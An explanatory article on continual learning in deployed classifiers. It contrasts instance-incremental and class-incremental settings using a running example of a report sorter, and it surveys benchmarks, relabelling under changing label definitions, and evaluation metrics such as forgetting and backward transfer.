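# Instance-incremental and class-incremental learning in deployed models

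## What changes when a released model keeps learning

Continual learning is the training of a machine-learning model in steps, on data that arrive over time and change along the way. Many researchers also call this "incremental learning" or "lifelong learning". In ordinary training, a team gathers a dataset, fits a model to it once and releases the result. The inputs then drift away from the dataset as people phrase things in new ways, equipment ages, and categories appear that the team did not anticipate.

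A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one class from a list. Learning from data that arrives after release is instance-incremental when the data consists of new examples of the listed classes, and class-incremental when it introduces classes that were not on the list.

Suppose a company uses a small text classifier to sort user reports into three classes: billing problems, technical faults and abuse by other users. The team trained it on a year of labelled reports, called the base data. In spring the company starts selling in a new country, where customers report the same three kinds of problem in wording that doesn't appear in the base data. In autumn, users begin to report stolen accounts, a fourth kind of problem for which the classifier has no label. Each time, the team collects and labels a batch of new reports, called an increment, and trains the model further on it. A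 method that handles the spring update well can fail badly in autumn, even though the team follows the same steps both times.

### How a classifier answers, and how it forgets

Most of a neural network's layers turn an input into a list of numbers, its features. A last layer computes from the features one score for each class. The scores can be any size, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to one. With n classes and scores z₁ to zₙ, the probability of class k is

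pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)).

Suppose a model scores a report 2 for billing, 1 for faults and 0 for abuse. Softmax converts these scores to probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and the model labels the report "billing". When the team adds a fourth output for stolen accounts, the softmax denominator gains a fourth term. If that output scores 3 on the same report, the probability of billing drops to 24%, even though its score is still 2.

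Training adjusts the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine features and scores, so that the correct class gets a higher probability. The usual loss, or measure of error on one example, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct class. All classes share the weights that compute the features, so an update that lowers the loss on new reports tends to move those weights away from the values that suited old reports. If training only on new data makes a network sharply worse at what it could do before, researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

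McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 found that even a little training on new data wiped out much of what simple networks had learned. Hinton and colleagues had guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes might mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks, as van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) recount in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*. McCloskey and Cohen called the forgetting "catastrophic" because people forget so much less. The same network can learn both tasks when the trainer interleaves them, so the forgetting is not due to a lack of capacity.

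In *Three types of incremental learning*, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) trained a small network on the ten handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, two digits at a time, and then tested whether it could tell all ten apart. It got 19.9% right, about what a network would score if it recognised only the last pair of digits. The same network trained on all the digits together got 98.2%.

### Why teams train on new data alone

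Researchers normally treat plain fine-tuning as the lower reference point and joint training as the upper one. Plain fine-tuning continues ordinary training but minimises the loss only on the newest increment, Dₜ. Joint training, or cumulative training, minimises the loss on all data gathered so far, from the base data D₀ to Dₜ. Lomonaco and Maltoni (2017), in *CORe50*, prefer to call the joint result a "target", because a clever enough sequence of updates could in principle beat it.

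Joint training is much safer, and according to van de Ven and colleagues, practitioners in industry tend to use it, retraining the whole network from scratch at intervals. But the computation required grows with every increment, and the team must keep all the old data, which may exceed the storage budget or break a privacy policy. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes saving resources as the main purpose of the field, with the ideal update using little more than training on the new examples would.

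These reasons matter more for some systems than for others. The report sorter is small, and retraining it on everything might take an afternoon, so the computation required is a poor reason for this company to avoid joint training. Privacy could still rule it out if the company has promised to delete users' reports after ninety days.

Several families of methods try to preserve old abilities without full retraining. Replay mixes stored or generated examples of earlier data into each update. Parameter regularisation penalises changes to the weights that seem most important for earlier data. Distillation trains the updated model to reproduce the old model's outputs on chosen inputs. All of these methods have drawbacks. Replay from stored examples brings back the storage and privacy problems, as *Drift-adaptive Representation Preservation for Domain-Incremental Learning* (2026) points out. A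 model that forgets less also often learns less from the new data, a trade-off called the stability–plasticity dilemma.

### The two settings, defined

Write C for the set of classes that the model knew at release. In instance-incremental learning every increment has the form

Dₜ = {(xᵢ, yᵢ) : yᵢ ∈ C},

a collection of inputs x with labels y, where every label lies in C and C never changes. This is the formulation of Nie, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Boundary-aware Knowledge Consolidation Generates Better Instance-Incremental Learner*. They add conditions with deployment in mind: the trainer has no access to earlier data, the network keeps its structure and size, and accuracy on a fixed test set should rise with each update, where older work mostly asked that it not fall. Their example is factory inspection. The categories of defect stay the same for years while the look of the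 defects varies, and a missed defect goes to market unless someone corrects the model quickly.

In class-incremental learning each increment Dₜ brings its own set of labels Yₜ, and no two increments share a class:

Yᵢ ∩ Yⱼ = ∅ whenever i ≠ j.

*Class-Incremental Learning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines class-incremental learning so that the test after step t covers every class in Y₁ ∪ Y₂ ∪ … ∪ Yₜ, and the model isn't told which step an input's class came from. The initial training counts as step 1. For the report sorter, Y₁ contains billing, faults and abuse, and Y₂ contains stolen accounts. After the autumn update, the model has to choose among all four. It must distinguish a stolen account from a billing complaint that mentions a strange charge, even if it never saw the two together in training.

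In *iCaRL*, Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016) gave an earlier definition that is stricter about resources. It requires a class-incremental learner's memory and computation to stay bounded, or at least grow very slowly, as classes accumulate. They added this condition to exclude joint training, which stores all the data and retrains on it.

The class-incremental problem arises in practice in monitoring systems. *OD-ViTFScL*, a paper on fault diagnosis in petrochemical plants, describes new kinds of fault that emerge without warning as equipment ages or operators change the process. Engineers may have one, five or ten labelled examples to train the model on.

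The rule that no class appears in two increments is a strong idealisation. Under it, the company would receive no more billing complaints from autumn onward. Cossu, Graffieti and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is Class-Incremental Enough for Continual Learning?* that the rule artificially worsens forgetting, because in most real environments old classes keep coming back and refresh the model. Zhou and colleagues call the setting "blurry" when old classes reappear, and agree that it is easier. The company's autumn increment would almost certainly be blurry. Results from strict class-incremental benchmarks may therefore overstate how much such a system will forget, unless the team recreates the strict setting by labelling and training on the new class alone.

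### Where the names come from

The distinction predates deep learning's interest in it. Zhou and Chen (2002), in work on decision trees, separated three kinds of incremental learning task, which *Open-environment machine learning* (Zhou, 2022) calls example-incremental, attribute-incremental and class-incremental. In attribute-incremental learning, the model gets new input features, as if the company's report form gained a field for the user's device. Zhou's example of a forest disease monitor faces several kinds of change at once. Invasive insects bring diseases that have no label, a model built on summer signals must also work in winter, and sensors stop working when their batteries die while foresters put out new ones.

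For image recognition, the CORe50 benchmark fixed a vocabulary in 2017. Lomonaco and Maltoni filmed 50 household objects in 11 sessions with different backgrounds and lighting, and used eight of the sessions for training. They then cut the same footage in three ways:

- New Instances: each batch is one session and shows all 50 objects, so that every class is familiar from the first batch on.
- New Classes: the first batch contains ten objects, and each of the eight later batches adds five that the model has not seen.
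- New Instances and Classes: 79 small batches bring familiar and unfamiliar objects mixed together.

New Instances is another name for instance-incremental learning, and New Classes "coincides with class-incremental learning" (Maltoni and Lomonaco, 2018, *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios*). Maltoni and Lomonaco thought the other two cases were often closer to real applications, but they ran their experiments on New Classes because other researchers were reporting results on it. Most research still focuses on class-incremental learning rather than instance-incremental learning, because new classes usually cause worse forgetting.

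Most papers now use a scheme that van de Ven and Tolias proposed in 2018 and van de Ven and colleagues formalised in 2022. It defines a context as an underlying source of data that can change over time, such as a season or a national market. It then sorts cases by whether the model is given the context of a test input and, if not, whether it has to infer the context.

| Scenario | What the model must produce | The report sorter after an update |
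|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | The label, given the input and its context | Someone says whether the report belongs to the old group of classes or the new one |
| Domain-incremental | The label, given the input alone; all contexts share the same labels | Reports from both countries arrive unmarked; the model picks one of three kinds |
| Class-incremental | The context and the label together, given the input alone | Reports arrive unmarked; the model picks one of four kinds |

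Task-incremental learning is the easy case because the model is told which group of classes each input belongs to. A team can keep a separate network for each group, so training on a new group doesn't overwrite what was learned earlier. In the report sorter, the newer group contains only one class, so telling the model that a report belongs to that group also tells it the class. A good score on a task-incremental test is no evidence that a model can classify inputs without being told the group.

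### Where instance-incremental and domain-incremental part ways

Cossu and colleagues treat New Instances and domain-incremental learning as the same thing. That is right for CORe50, where each new batch has new pictures and its own background and lighting. The spring update of the report sorter also fits both terms, because it keeps the same three labels and adds inputs from a new source.

Wang and colleagues call learning instance-incremental when all the examples belong to one task, share one distribution and arrive in batches. They call it domain-incremental when the labels stay the same but the distribution of inputs changes. By these definitions, another month of billing complaints from the same customers in the same language is instance-incremental only. Nie and colleagues use "instance-incremental" more broadly, for any learning with a fixed label set, including cases where the lighting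 changes or a new breed appears within the class "dog". Their definition fits deployed systems better, because a team that receives a batch of misclassified reports seldom knows whether the distribution has shifted or the model was already weak on such reports.

There is also a mismatch in the other direction, because domain-incremental learning requires the possible outputs to stay the same but doesn't require them to be classes. Van de Ven and colleagues give the example of learning to drive in different weather.

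Even current papers describe class-incremental learning differently. *MILE* (2026), a paper on image segmentation, names class-incremental and domain-incremental learning as the two main settings and describes the input distribution as fixed in the class-incremental setting. Wang and colleagues describe the input distribution as differing between class-incremental tasks. Their description seems more natural, since reports about stolen accounts are worded differently from reports about billing.

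### A different meaning in data-stream software

"Instance-incremental" has a different meaning in work on data streams, where examples arrive without end and the program cannot keep them. *Batch-incremental versus instance-incremental learning in dynamic and evolving data* (Read, Bifet and colleagues, 2012) uses it for methods that learn from each example as it arrives, in contrast to methods that first gather examples into batches. *RiverText* (Iturra-Bocaz and Bravo-Marquez, 2023), a Python library that learns numerical representations of words from a stream of text, uses the term the same way. Its "instance incremental" mode updates the model after every tweet and then discards the tweet, while its "batch incremental" mode waits for a small group of tweets before updating.

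This meaning concerns only the size of the update. The company could feed its autumn reports to the model one at a time, and the procedure would be instance-incremental in a stream library's terms even though the reports introduced a new class. *Resilient Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) studies a stream that delivers one example per step and also introduces new classes. "Streaming" or "one-by-one" learning is a safer name for updating a model on one example at a time.

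Other papers mix up the terms differently. *From Lab to Pocket* (2024), on a mobile application for COVID-19 screening, equates "instance incremental" with task-incremental learning and "attribute incremental" with domain-incremental learning. Neither pair is equivalent under the definitions above, so a result reported as instance-incremental in such a paper may come from a test that gave the model a hint about the context.

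## Working out which setting a system faces

The spring and autumn updates of the report sorter are easy to tell apart because each changes one thing. Many real increments are messier. Once the team has labelled a sample of the new data, though, four questions are usually enough to place it:

1. Has the meaning of an existing label changed? If so, some labels in the stored data are now wrong or too vague, and the team has to deal with them before it uses the data for an update or a test.
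2. Can the correct answer be one that the model has never learned to give? If not, the setting is instance-incremental and the team can stop here.
3. Must the model separate classes that never appeared in the same increment? If so, the setting is class-incremental. If something outside the model always shows which group of classes an input belongs to, the setting is the easier task-incremental one.
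4. Do old classes keep appearing in the new data? If they do, the stream is mixed, and it matters how often each class returns.

A new class is still new to a model that has reserved an output for it, because the model has yet to learn when to use that output. In their class-incremental tests, van de Ven and colleagues kept the outputs for all classes active from the start, and found that this made little difference compared with activating each output when its class arrived.

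### The same data under either setting

The setting depends on the labels as well as the data. Split MNIST, the digit test from the previous section, presents digits in pairs, starting with 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. If the model only has to say whether a digit is odd or even, the first pair includes both classes, and each later pair adds new shapes to them. The outputs stay fixed, so the setting is instance-incremental. If the model has to say which digit it sees, each pair adds two new classes, so the setting is class-incremental, even though the images and their order are the same. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that 0 and 2 belong to the same class in the odd-or-even version and to different classes in the other.

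In the odd-or-even version, every increment contains examples of both answers, so training always teaches the model to separate them. When the model has to name the digit, no increment contains both a 1 and a 2, so plain fine-tuning never compares them directly. Even the odd-or-even version is hard, because plain fine-tuning ended at about 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

A team's choice of labels therefore partly determines how difficult its task is. Suppose the company's sorter only had to name the department that should handle each report, and the abuse department also handled stolen accounts. The autumn reports would then be new examples of a known class, but the abuse department would have to do the finer sorting by hand. Malware detection involves the same choice, since a detector can either flag a file as malicious or name its malware family.

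A model may handle new inputs poorly even when its set of outputs is fixed. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two cases by where the new inputs fall. In a "zoom-in" drift, they concentrate in a region that the earlier data covered thinly, so the model has learned only a rough boundary there. An example is a sudden rise in a rare type of billing complaint. In an "expansionary" drift, the inputs come from a region that the earlier data didn't cover at all, as when the abuse department receives its first reports of stolen accounts.

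### When old classes keep coming back

Class-incremental learning with repetition is another name for the "blurry" setting, in which old classes return alongside new ones. In 2021, Cossu and colleagues argued that benchmarks without repetition exaggerate forgetting and also distort the choice of method. Replay does well on these benchmarks because it supplies the repetition they leave out, so its lead may shrink when the incoming data already repeats old classes. They also worried that too much focus on forgetting would lead researchers to neglect other goals, such as using old knowledge to learn new classes faster. They didn't want to abandon the strict, no-repetition protocol, which researchers can quickly set up from any existing dataset.

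The argument for the strict protocol is that it isolates one problem. If a model can still recognise a class that never returns, that ability must have survived the updates, whereas a good score on a class that returns every week may come from the method or from the fresh examples. Van de Ven and colleagues defend the protocol as a convenient way to study each scenario's challenges separately, but agree that it doesn't reflect how real data change. Their definitions also allow classes to repeat, because they define a scenario by what the model has to output and describe the schedule of class arrivals separately.

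Both points hold: a strict test shows whether a method can preserve a class unaided, not how much a deployed system will forget.

Hemati, Cossu and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Incremental Learning with Repetition*, measured how much difference it makes when classes repeat across increments. They wrote a generator that divides a dataset into N increments with K classes each and uses every example exactly once. With the ten MNIST digits and N = 5, setting K = 2 gives Split MNIST, and K = 10 gives a stream in which every increment has new examples of all ten digits. Values in between give mixed streams. On two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, replay's lead shrank as K rose, although most other methods needed a lot of repetition to match it. The exception was distillation on Tiny ImageNet, which caught up with replay quickly and then overtook it, without storing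 any old examples.

Even plain fine-tuning benefited when classes repeated. In streams of 500 increments, each class had a 20% chance of reappearing in any increment after its first. Early on, accuracy on a class dropped to zero as soon as an increment left it out. These drops became smaller as the stream went on, and fine-tuning trailed replay by about 25 percentage points after 100 increments and 7 after 500.

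Rare classes gained much less. In another test on CIFAR-100, most classes appeared in every increment after their first, but one class in ten had only a 10% chance of appearing in each. Plain fine-tuning scored 58.0% over all classes but 5.0% on earlier classes that were missing from the current increment. A version of replay that reserves more of its memory for rarely seen classes scored 60.8% overall and 52.2% on the missing classes. A team that looked only at overall accuracy would see a gain of less than three points and might decide that replay wasn't worth using. That could be a bad mistake for the company, because stolen accounts may well be both rare and serious.

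Repetition can also reverse the ranking of methods. In *Continual Learning in the Presence of Repetition*, Hemati, Pellegrini and colleagues (2024) report on a competition that used CIFAR-100 streams of 50 increments and barred entrants from storing old images. The winning team trained two new copies of the network on each increment. To score a class at test time, it averaged the outputs of the copies from the last three increments that had contained the class, weighting the newest most heavily. After the competition, three of the finalists' methods were also tested on a stream without repetition, in which each of 20 increments brought five new classes.

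| Method | Accuracy with repetition | Accuracy without repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Winning entry | 62.75% | 24.30% |
| Third-placed entry | 41.11% | 3.39% |
| Fourth-placed entry | 40.91% | 7.59% |
| Replay with 2,000 stored images | 21.91% | 25.35% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 7.83% | 1.67% |
| Joint training | 65.12% | 65.12% |

Without repetition, simple replay beat all three, but it beat the winner by only one point and used stored images, which the entrants were not allowed to use. The winner's near match with joint training is also somewhat less impressive than it looks, because the winner used 100 networks and the joint figure comes from only one. Hemati and colleagues suspect that repetition suits such collections of networks because each class appears alongside different classes in different increments, which leads the networks to learn a richer set of features.

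Plain fine-tuning did badly in the competition even with repetition. The competition's streams were a tenth as long as those in which fine-tuning nearly caught up with replay, so returning classes may not protect a model through its first few dozen updates.

### A mixed stream that was hardly mixed

A benchmark can contain both new and familiar classes and still test mostly one setting. In CORe50's first mixed protocol, the first of the 79 batches contained ten objects and each later batch contained five. The objects were chosen at random, and almost all 50 had appeared within 10 to 15 batches. The remaining batches introduced hardly any new objects, so the test was very close to the New Instances setting.

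*Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning over Small Non-I.I.D. Batches* (Lomonaco, Maltoni and Pellegrini, 2019) corrected this with NICv2, a protocol that spreads the first appearances more evenly over the stream. Of its three versions, one keeps the 79 batches, another has 196 with two objects in each batch after the first, and the last has 391 with a single object in each.

Plain fine-tuning, distillation and parameter regularisation all did fairly well with 79 batches, worse with 196, and failed to learn with 391. The better of the team's two methods finished between 55% and 65%, depending on the version, compared with about 85% for joint training. All three versions include the later introductions, so the results show the effect of smaller batches but not how much harder those introductions made the test.

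On the 391-batch version, even the team's best methods at first stayed below 17%. The main cause was batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales features using averages over a small group of examples. Those averages become unreliable when all the examples are nearly alike. The team had initially suspected that a batch with only one class gave the model nothing to contrast it with, but after they replaced these layers with a more stable kind, the model could learn from one object at a time.

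A team that builds a test stream from its own data can check the stream for the flaw found in the first CORe50 protocol by noting the increment in which each class first appears. If nearly all of them appear early, the later scores barely measure how well the system learns new classes.

### New classes and changing inputs at once

By winter, customers in the new country may also report stolen accounts, in wording that earlier reports of them never used. Both the kind of problem and the source of the reports have changed. Van de Ven and colleagues allow for such mixtures by treating each aspect as a separate dimension of the context, so the country can be domain-incremental while the kind of problem is class-incremental. The team can go through the four questions once for each thing that changed.

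*Generalized Incremental Learning under Concept Drift across Evolving Data Streams* (Yu, Lu and Zhang, 2026) studies an especially hard mixture of settings. The model starts with plenty of labelled data. Each later session brings new classes with only a few labelled examples each, along with unlabelled inputs that may belong to any class so far. The distribution of these unlabelled inputs is different in every session. The model has to learn the new classes from the labelled examples and adapt to the shifting inputs without labels.

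In their test on CIFAR-100, the model began with 60 classes and gained five per session, with five labelled examples of each. The researchers distorted the test images differently in each session, for instance with blur, fog or noise. Accuracy fell from 76.55% at the start to 20.35% in the eighth session, the best result of all the methods they compared.

Much of the fall in accuracy seems to come from the distortions rather than the growing number of classes. On a second dataset, miniImageNet, the same method scored 75.37% at the start and 13.51% in the first session, when the researchers altered the images' contrast. In the second session they warped the images instead, and accuracy rose to 55.71% even though the model had five more classes to tell apart. When a stream mixes new classes with distorted images, a single accuracy figure can't separate their effects.

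Yu and colleagues also assume that each class is new in at most one session, and they acknowledge that their setting leaves out inputs from classes that nobody has labelled yet. The company might therefore face a more complex problem than even this broad formulation covers.

### When a label changes its meaning

In all the cases so far, labels that were correct when assigned stay correct. The 2026 guide by Cossu and colleagues calls this kind of change "virtual drift", even when it adds classes. In "real drift", the correct label for the same input changes. Some forgetting is then desirable, because the model should stop giving answers that have become wrong.

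*Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (Lamaakal, 2026) gives the example of a rule that flags transactions above 5,000 until someone lowers the threshold to 3,000. A stored transaction of 4,000 that was correctly labelled "ordinary" is now mislabelled, though the transaction itself has not changed.

When the rule for assigning labels changes but the two possible outputs stay the same, the update looks instance-incremental, though it is neither instance-incremental nor class-incremental learning. Replaying the stored examples with their old labels would teach the model the old rule, and distillation would copy the old model's outdated answers. On a test set with the old labels, the model's correct new answers would be scored as forgetting.

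When the definition is an explicit rule, a program can find the labels that need correcting. If Q is the old rule and Q′ the new one, the affected records are those stored records z for which

Q(z) ≠ Q′(z).

In the example, these are the transactions above 3,000 and up to 5,000. Applying a complicated rule to millions of records can be slow, so Lamaakal tracks which conditions decided each old label and skips records whose label can't have changed. For example, if a rule flags only transactions that are both foreign and above the threshold, moving the threshold can't change the label of a domestic transaction. The method relabels the affected records and trains the model on them together with a sample of unaffected ones.

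Lamaakal tested this on four datasets covering payments, census records, network traffic and scientific papers. On average, leaving the old model alone gave 82.7% accuracy, replay gave 89.2%, and relabelling everything and retraining gave 92.8%. The targeted repair reached 92.3%, re-examined only 14.7% of the records and took 179 seconds, compared with 993 for full retraining. Conditions in this comparison were favourable because a program could apply the revised rules without human help. Where people apply a definition by judgement, as with the content policy behind a safety filter, someone has to reread the doubtful examples.

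Splitting a class is a milder change, because it leaves the old labels true but too coarse. The company might divide billing problems into refunds and disputed charges. Lin, Pathak and colleagues study such revisions in *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies* (2022), and note that class-incremental learning normally assumes new classes are unrelated to old ones. One of their examples is Mapillary, a dataset of street scenes whose makers went from 66 classes to 116, splitting "sidewalk" into "sidewalk" and "driveway" and merging some other classes. *CLEO* (2024) also allows for splits that cover only part of the old class.

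Lin and colleagues recommend that a team with a fixed labelling budget label new examples rather than relabel old ones, assuming both cost the same per example. The old examples remain useful because their coarse labels still narrow down the possible fine labels.

They tested this on iNaturalist photographs of living things, moving from 123 broad biological groups to 810 species. A model trained on both the old and the new examples reached 82.98%. Using the known relation between groups and species raised this to 84.34%, close to the 84.51% reached when every example had a species label. The recommendation doesn't apply to the transaction rule, because some of the old labels there are false and keeping them would do harm.

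When a system has a catch-all class such as "other", adding a new class can change what the catch-all covers. If the report sorter had such a class, its stored data might already include a few reports of stolen accounts labelled "other". Those labels would be out of date after the autumn update, and replaying them would train the model to put stolen accounts in the wrong class. The team would need to search the old "other" reports for stolen accounts before using them again.

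## Designing the test for each setting

Once a team knows which setting an update belongs to, it can decide what to test the model on and whether to expect accuracy to rise or fall. After the spring update, the report sorter still chooses among three classes, so the team can test the old and new versions on the same test set and expect the new one to score higher. The autumn update adds a fourth class, so the two versions no longer perform the same task, and a lower score may not mean that the update went badly.

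### When the classes stay fixed

One fixed test set is enough for the spring update if it contains reports from both countries. The team should score the two groups separately as well as together, because a gain on the new country's reports can raise the combined score even when the model gets worse on the old country's.

Nie and colleagues use two measures for this setting. Write Pₜ(D) for the accuracy on data D after update t, with P₀ for the released model. Performance promotion adds up the changes on a fixed test set over T updates:

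PP = Σₜ₌₁ᵀ [Pₜ(D_test) − Pₜ₋₁(D_test)] = P_T(D_test) − P₀(D_test).

The intermediate terms cancel, so a bad dip after the third of ten updates does not affect the total. A team that releases every version should also report each Pₜ.

The second measure is the accuracy change on the base data:

Δ_base = P_T(D₀) − P₀(D₀).

A negative value means a loss. But the released model was trained on D₀, and networks usually score higher on training examples than on new ones because they have partly memorised them. An update can erase some of that memorised detail without making the model less accurate on new examples. In the CIFAR-100 test by Nie and colleagues, plain fine-tuning lost 9.03 points on the base data, while accuracy on the test set barely changed. Joint training, which keeps training on the base data, lost only 0.13. Part of the nine-point drop may therefore be lost memorisation. A team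 can avoid this ambiguity by setting aside some base-period examples before the first training run and measuring the change on those.

### Three ways to test a growing list of classes

For the New Classes protocol of CORe50, Lomonaco and Maltoni considered three test sets:

- **Only the classes seen so far.** The test grows with the model's list of classes. It also gets harder at every step, which makes it difficult to see how much each update taught the model.
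- **All classes from the start.** The test never changes, but until the last step it includes objects that the model has not yet learned. After the first batch, which covers 10 of the 50 objects, even a perfect learner scores only 20%. Later on, a rising score can hide losses on old classes as long as the gains on new ones are larger.
- **All classes, with the option to reject.** The model can decline to name an object if its highest class probability falls below a threshold. The score then depends on the threshold, so each step produces a curve instead of a single number, and two methods are harder to compare.

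Lomonaco and Maltoni thought the third option the most realistic but chose the second because it is simple and let them use the same test images for New Instances, New Classes and the mixed protocol. Lomonaco, Pellegrini and colleagues (2020) kept the fixed test set for a later contest on CORe50, described in *CVPR 2020 Continual Learning in Computer Vision Competition*. Most class-incremental research uses the first option, which is part of Zhou and colleagues' definition of the setting.

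### Two models, three verdicts

Suppose two models learn six classes in three increments of two classes each, counting the initial training as the first. The test set has 100 examples per class. Model A adapts freely to each increment, while model B keeps most of its weights fixed. Their accuracy on each pair of classes might look like this:

| | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
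| Model A after increment 1 | 99% | | |
| Model A after increment 2 | 64% | 98% | |
| Model A after increment 3 | 24% | 40% | 98% |
| Model B after increment 1 | 84% | | |
| Model B after increment 2 | 72% | 78% | |
| Model B after increment 3 | 66% | 68% | 73% |

For the test with rejection, suppose that after increment 2 model A correctly names 75% of the examples from known classes and rejects 30% of those from the two unknown classes. Model B names 72% and rejects 90%. The three tests then give these scores:

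| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Seen classes only, after increments 1, 2 and 3 | 99%, 81%, 54% | 84%, 75%, 69% |
| All classes, after increments 1, 2 and 3 | 33%, 54%, 54% | 28%, 50%, 69% |
| All classes with rejection, after increment 2 | 60% | 78% |

After increment 2, model A is 6 points ahead on the classes it was trained on, but 18 points behind when it also has to detect unseen classes. The second result matters more to the company because customers were reporting stolen accounts before the sorter had a label for them.

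The first two tests can also rank two models differently based on the same answers. Averaged over the three increments, model A leads 78% to 76% on seen classes, but model B leads 49% to 47% on all classes. The fixed test multiplies each score by the share of classes seen so far, so it gives more weight to later increments, where model A does badly.

Model A scored 54% on the fixed test after both the second and third increments, answering 324 of the 600 examples correctly each time. When it learned the last two classes, it gained 196 correct answers on them and lost 196 on the older classes.

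### The usual summary measures

Write aₜ,ⱼ for the accuracy on the classes of increment j after the model has learned increment t, and Aₜ for the accuracy over all classes seen by then. Final accuracy is A_T, the score after the last increment. Average incremental accuracy is the mean over the whole sequence:

Ā = (A₁ + A₂ + … + A_T) / T.

*Continuum* (2021), which describes a software library for continual-learning experiments, credits this measure to Rebuffi and colleagues. The measure distinguishes models that reach the same final accuracy but were more or less accurate along the way. That difference matters in a deployed system because its users have to work with every intermediate version. But a model with a high average can still end with low accuracy, as model A does.

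Average forgetting compares the final accuracy on each older group with the best the model ever had on it. Michel, Chierchia and colleagues (2023), in *New metrics for analyzing continual learners*, define it as

F_T = (1 / (T − 1)) Σⱼ₌₁ᵀ⁻¹ [max(aⱼ,ⱼ, …, a_T₋₁,ⱼ) − a_T,ⱼ].

Backward transfer asks whether later training helped or hurt the older groups. In its simpler form, it compares the final accuracy with the accuracy just after the model learned the group:

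B_T = (1 / (T − 1)) Σⱼ₌₁ᵀ⁻¹ [a_T,ⱼ − aⱼ,ⱼ].

Model A's average forgetting is 66.5 points and model B's is 14. Their backward transfer is -66.5 and -14, because both models were most accurate on each group right after learning it. The two measures differ by more than their sign when accuracy on a group rises after the model learns it and then falls. If accuracy goes from 80% to 90% and then to 85%, forgetting is 5 points and backward transfer is +5. *Class Incremental Learning from First Principles* (Ashtekar, Zhu and Honavar, 2025) also gives a version of backward transfer that uses the maximum, so a team should state which formula it used.

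A model can score well on forgetting by learning very little. Intransigence measures this failure to learn as a*ⱼ − aⱼ,ⱼ, where a*ⱼ is a jointly trained model's accuracy on group j and aⱼ,ⱼ is the incremental model's accuracy on that group just after training on it. If joint training reached 98% on the second pair of classes, intransigence on that pair would be zero for model A and 20 points for model B.

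All of these averages can mislead when the groups differ in size. Many benchmarks start with a large base group and then add a few classes at a time, and *Rethinking Few-shot Class-incremental Learning* (2024) points out that the base classes then dominate the score. With 60 base classes and five new ones, a model that gets 75% on the base classes and 0% on the new ones still scores 69% overall.

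### Falling accuracy without forgetting

Accuracy over a growing list of classes can fall even if the model has forgotten nothing. Michel and colleagues show this with a classifier that guesses at random and so has learned nothing it could forget. It is right 50% of the time with two classes, and 10% of the time after five increments of two classes each. By the formula above, it has "forgotten" 40 points on the first pair and 16 on average.

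A model that does learn new classes can also be scored as forgetting when it has forgotten nothing. For example, a model that sorts customer messages may still separate billing from faults as well as before, and separate stolen accounts from another class, but never have learned to tell billing from stolen accounts. Its accuracy on billing falls because it now has more classes to choose from, and the forgetting measure counts the whole drop as forgetting.

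To correct for this, Michel and colleagues rescale accuracy by the share of classes seen so far. If Cₜ is the number of classes after increment t, the rescaled accuracy is

(Cₜ / C_T) × Aₜ.

When every class has the same number of test examples, this is the score on CORe50's fixed test set, so the second option already includes the correction. A flat line means accuracy is falling as fast as a random guesser's. In a test that added 200 classes two at a time, the ordinary accuracy of a simple replay method declined throughout, which was uninformative. Its rescaled accuracy levelled off after about 65 of the 100 increments, a sign that the method had stopped accumulating knowledge.

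Ashtekar and colleagues offer a more direct check, which they call across-task discrimination. Let M be a table whose entry M(m, n) is the share of class m's test examples that the model labels as class n. For the set G of classes learned in one increment, the measure is

(1 / |G|) Σ M(m, n), summed over all m and n in G.

One measure is the share of examples that the model places in the right group of classes, even if it picks the wrong class within that group. Suppose a model that sorts reports into three classes later learns a new one, stolen accounts. If it places 95% of reports from the original classes in the right group but labels only 70% of them correctly, most of its errors are confusions among the original classes. If both figures are near 70%, most of the errors are reports mislabelled as stolen accounts.

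### What to report with the score

A score is hard to interpret without the results of the two reference models, the memory each method used, the order of the increments, the recall for each class, and the dates of the test data.

A method's score should appear beside those of plain fine-tuning and joint training on the same data. Lomonaco and Maltoni consider the gap between a method and joint training more informative than the method's accuracy, since a larger network can raise accuracy without improving how well it learns in steps.

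Comparisons between methods can mislead if they ignore memory and computation. On CIFAR-100, Zhou and colleagues found that DER, a method that adds a new network for each increment, beat the replay method iCaRL by 9.07 points, but DER stored ten times as many network weights. One of these small networks takes up as much memory as about 603 of the dataset's images. When Zhou and colleagues gave iCaRL enough extra stored images to equalize memory use, DER's lead shrank to 1.74 points. Ashtekar and colleagues cite an analysis in which several well-known methods needed more computation than retraining on all the data at every step, which defeats much of their purpose. In the CORe50 contest, Lomonaco and colleagues counted running time, working memory and disk space in each team's score.

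**Order of increments.** Researchers typically try three to five random orders and report the mean and spread. *The Lie of the Average* (Lai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) checked this practice by running all 90 possible orders of six CIFAR-100 classes learned two at a time. The final accuracy of L2P, a method that adapts a large pre-trained network through small trainable inputs, ranged from 71.8% to 92.5%. Sampling three random orders had given a range of 83.8% to 87.3%.

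Lai and colleagues recommend testing one easy, one hard and one random order. They find the easy and hard orders by comparing the meanings of the class names. The hard order puts similar classes, such as apples and pears, in the same increment, so that successive increments have little in common. The easy order spreads similar classes across increments. For L2P, testing these orders gave a range of 72.8% to 92.0%, very close to the true range. The approach works less well for some other methods. For DER, the worst order gave 16.8%, but the order meant to be hard gave 26.4%, slightly further off than the random orders.

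The company can't choose the order in which new problems appear. Only the actual order matters for an update that has already happened, but a team choosing a method for future updates should know how badly each method could perform with an unlucky order.

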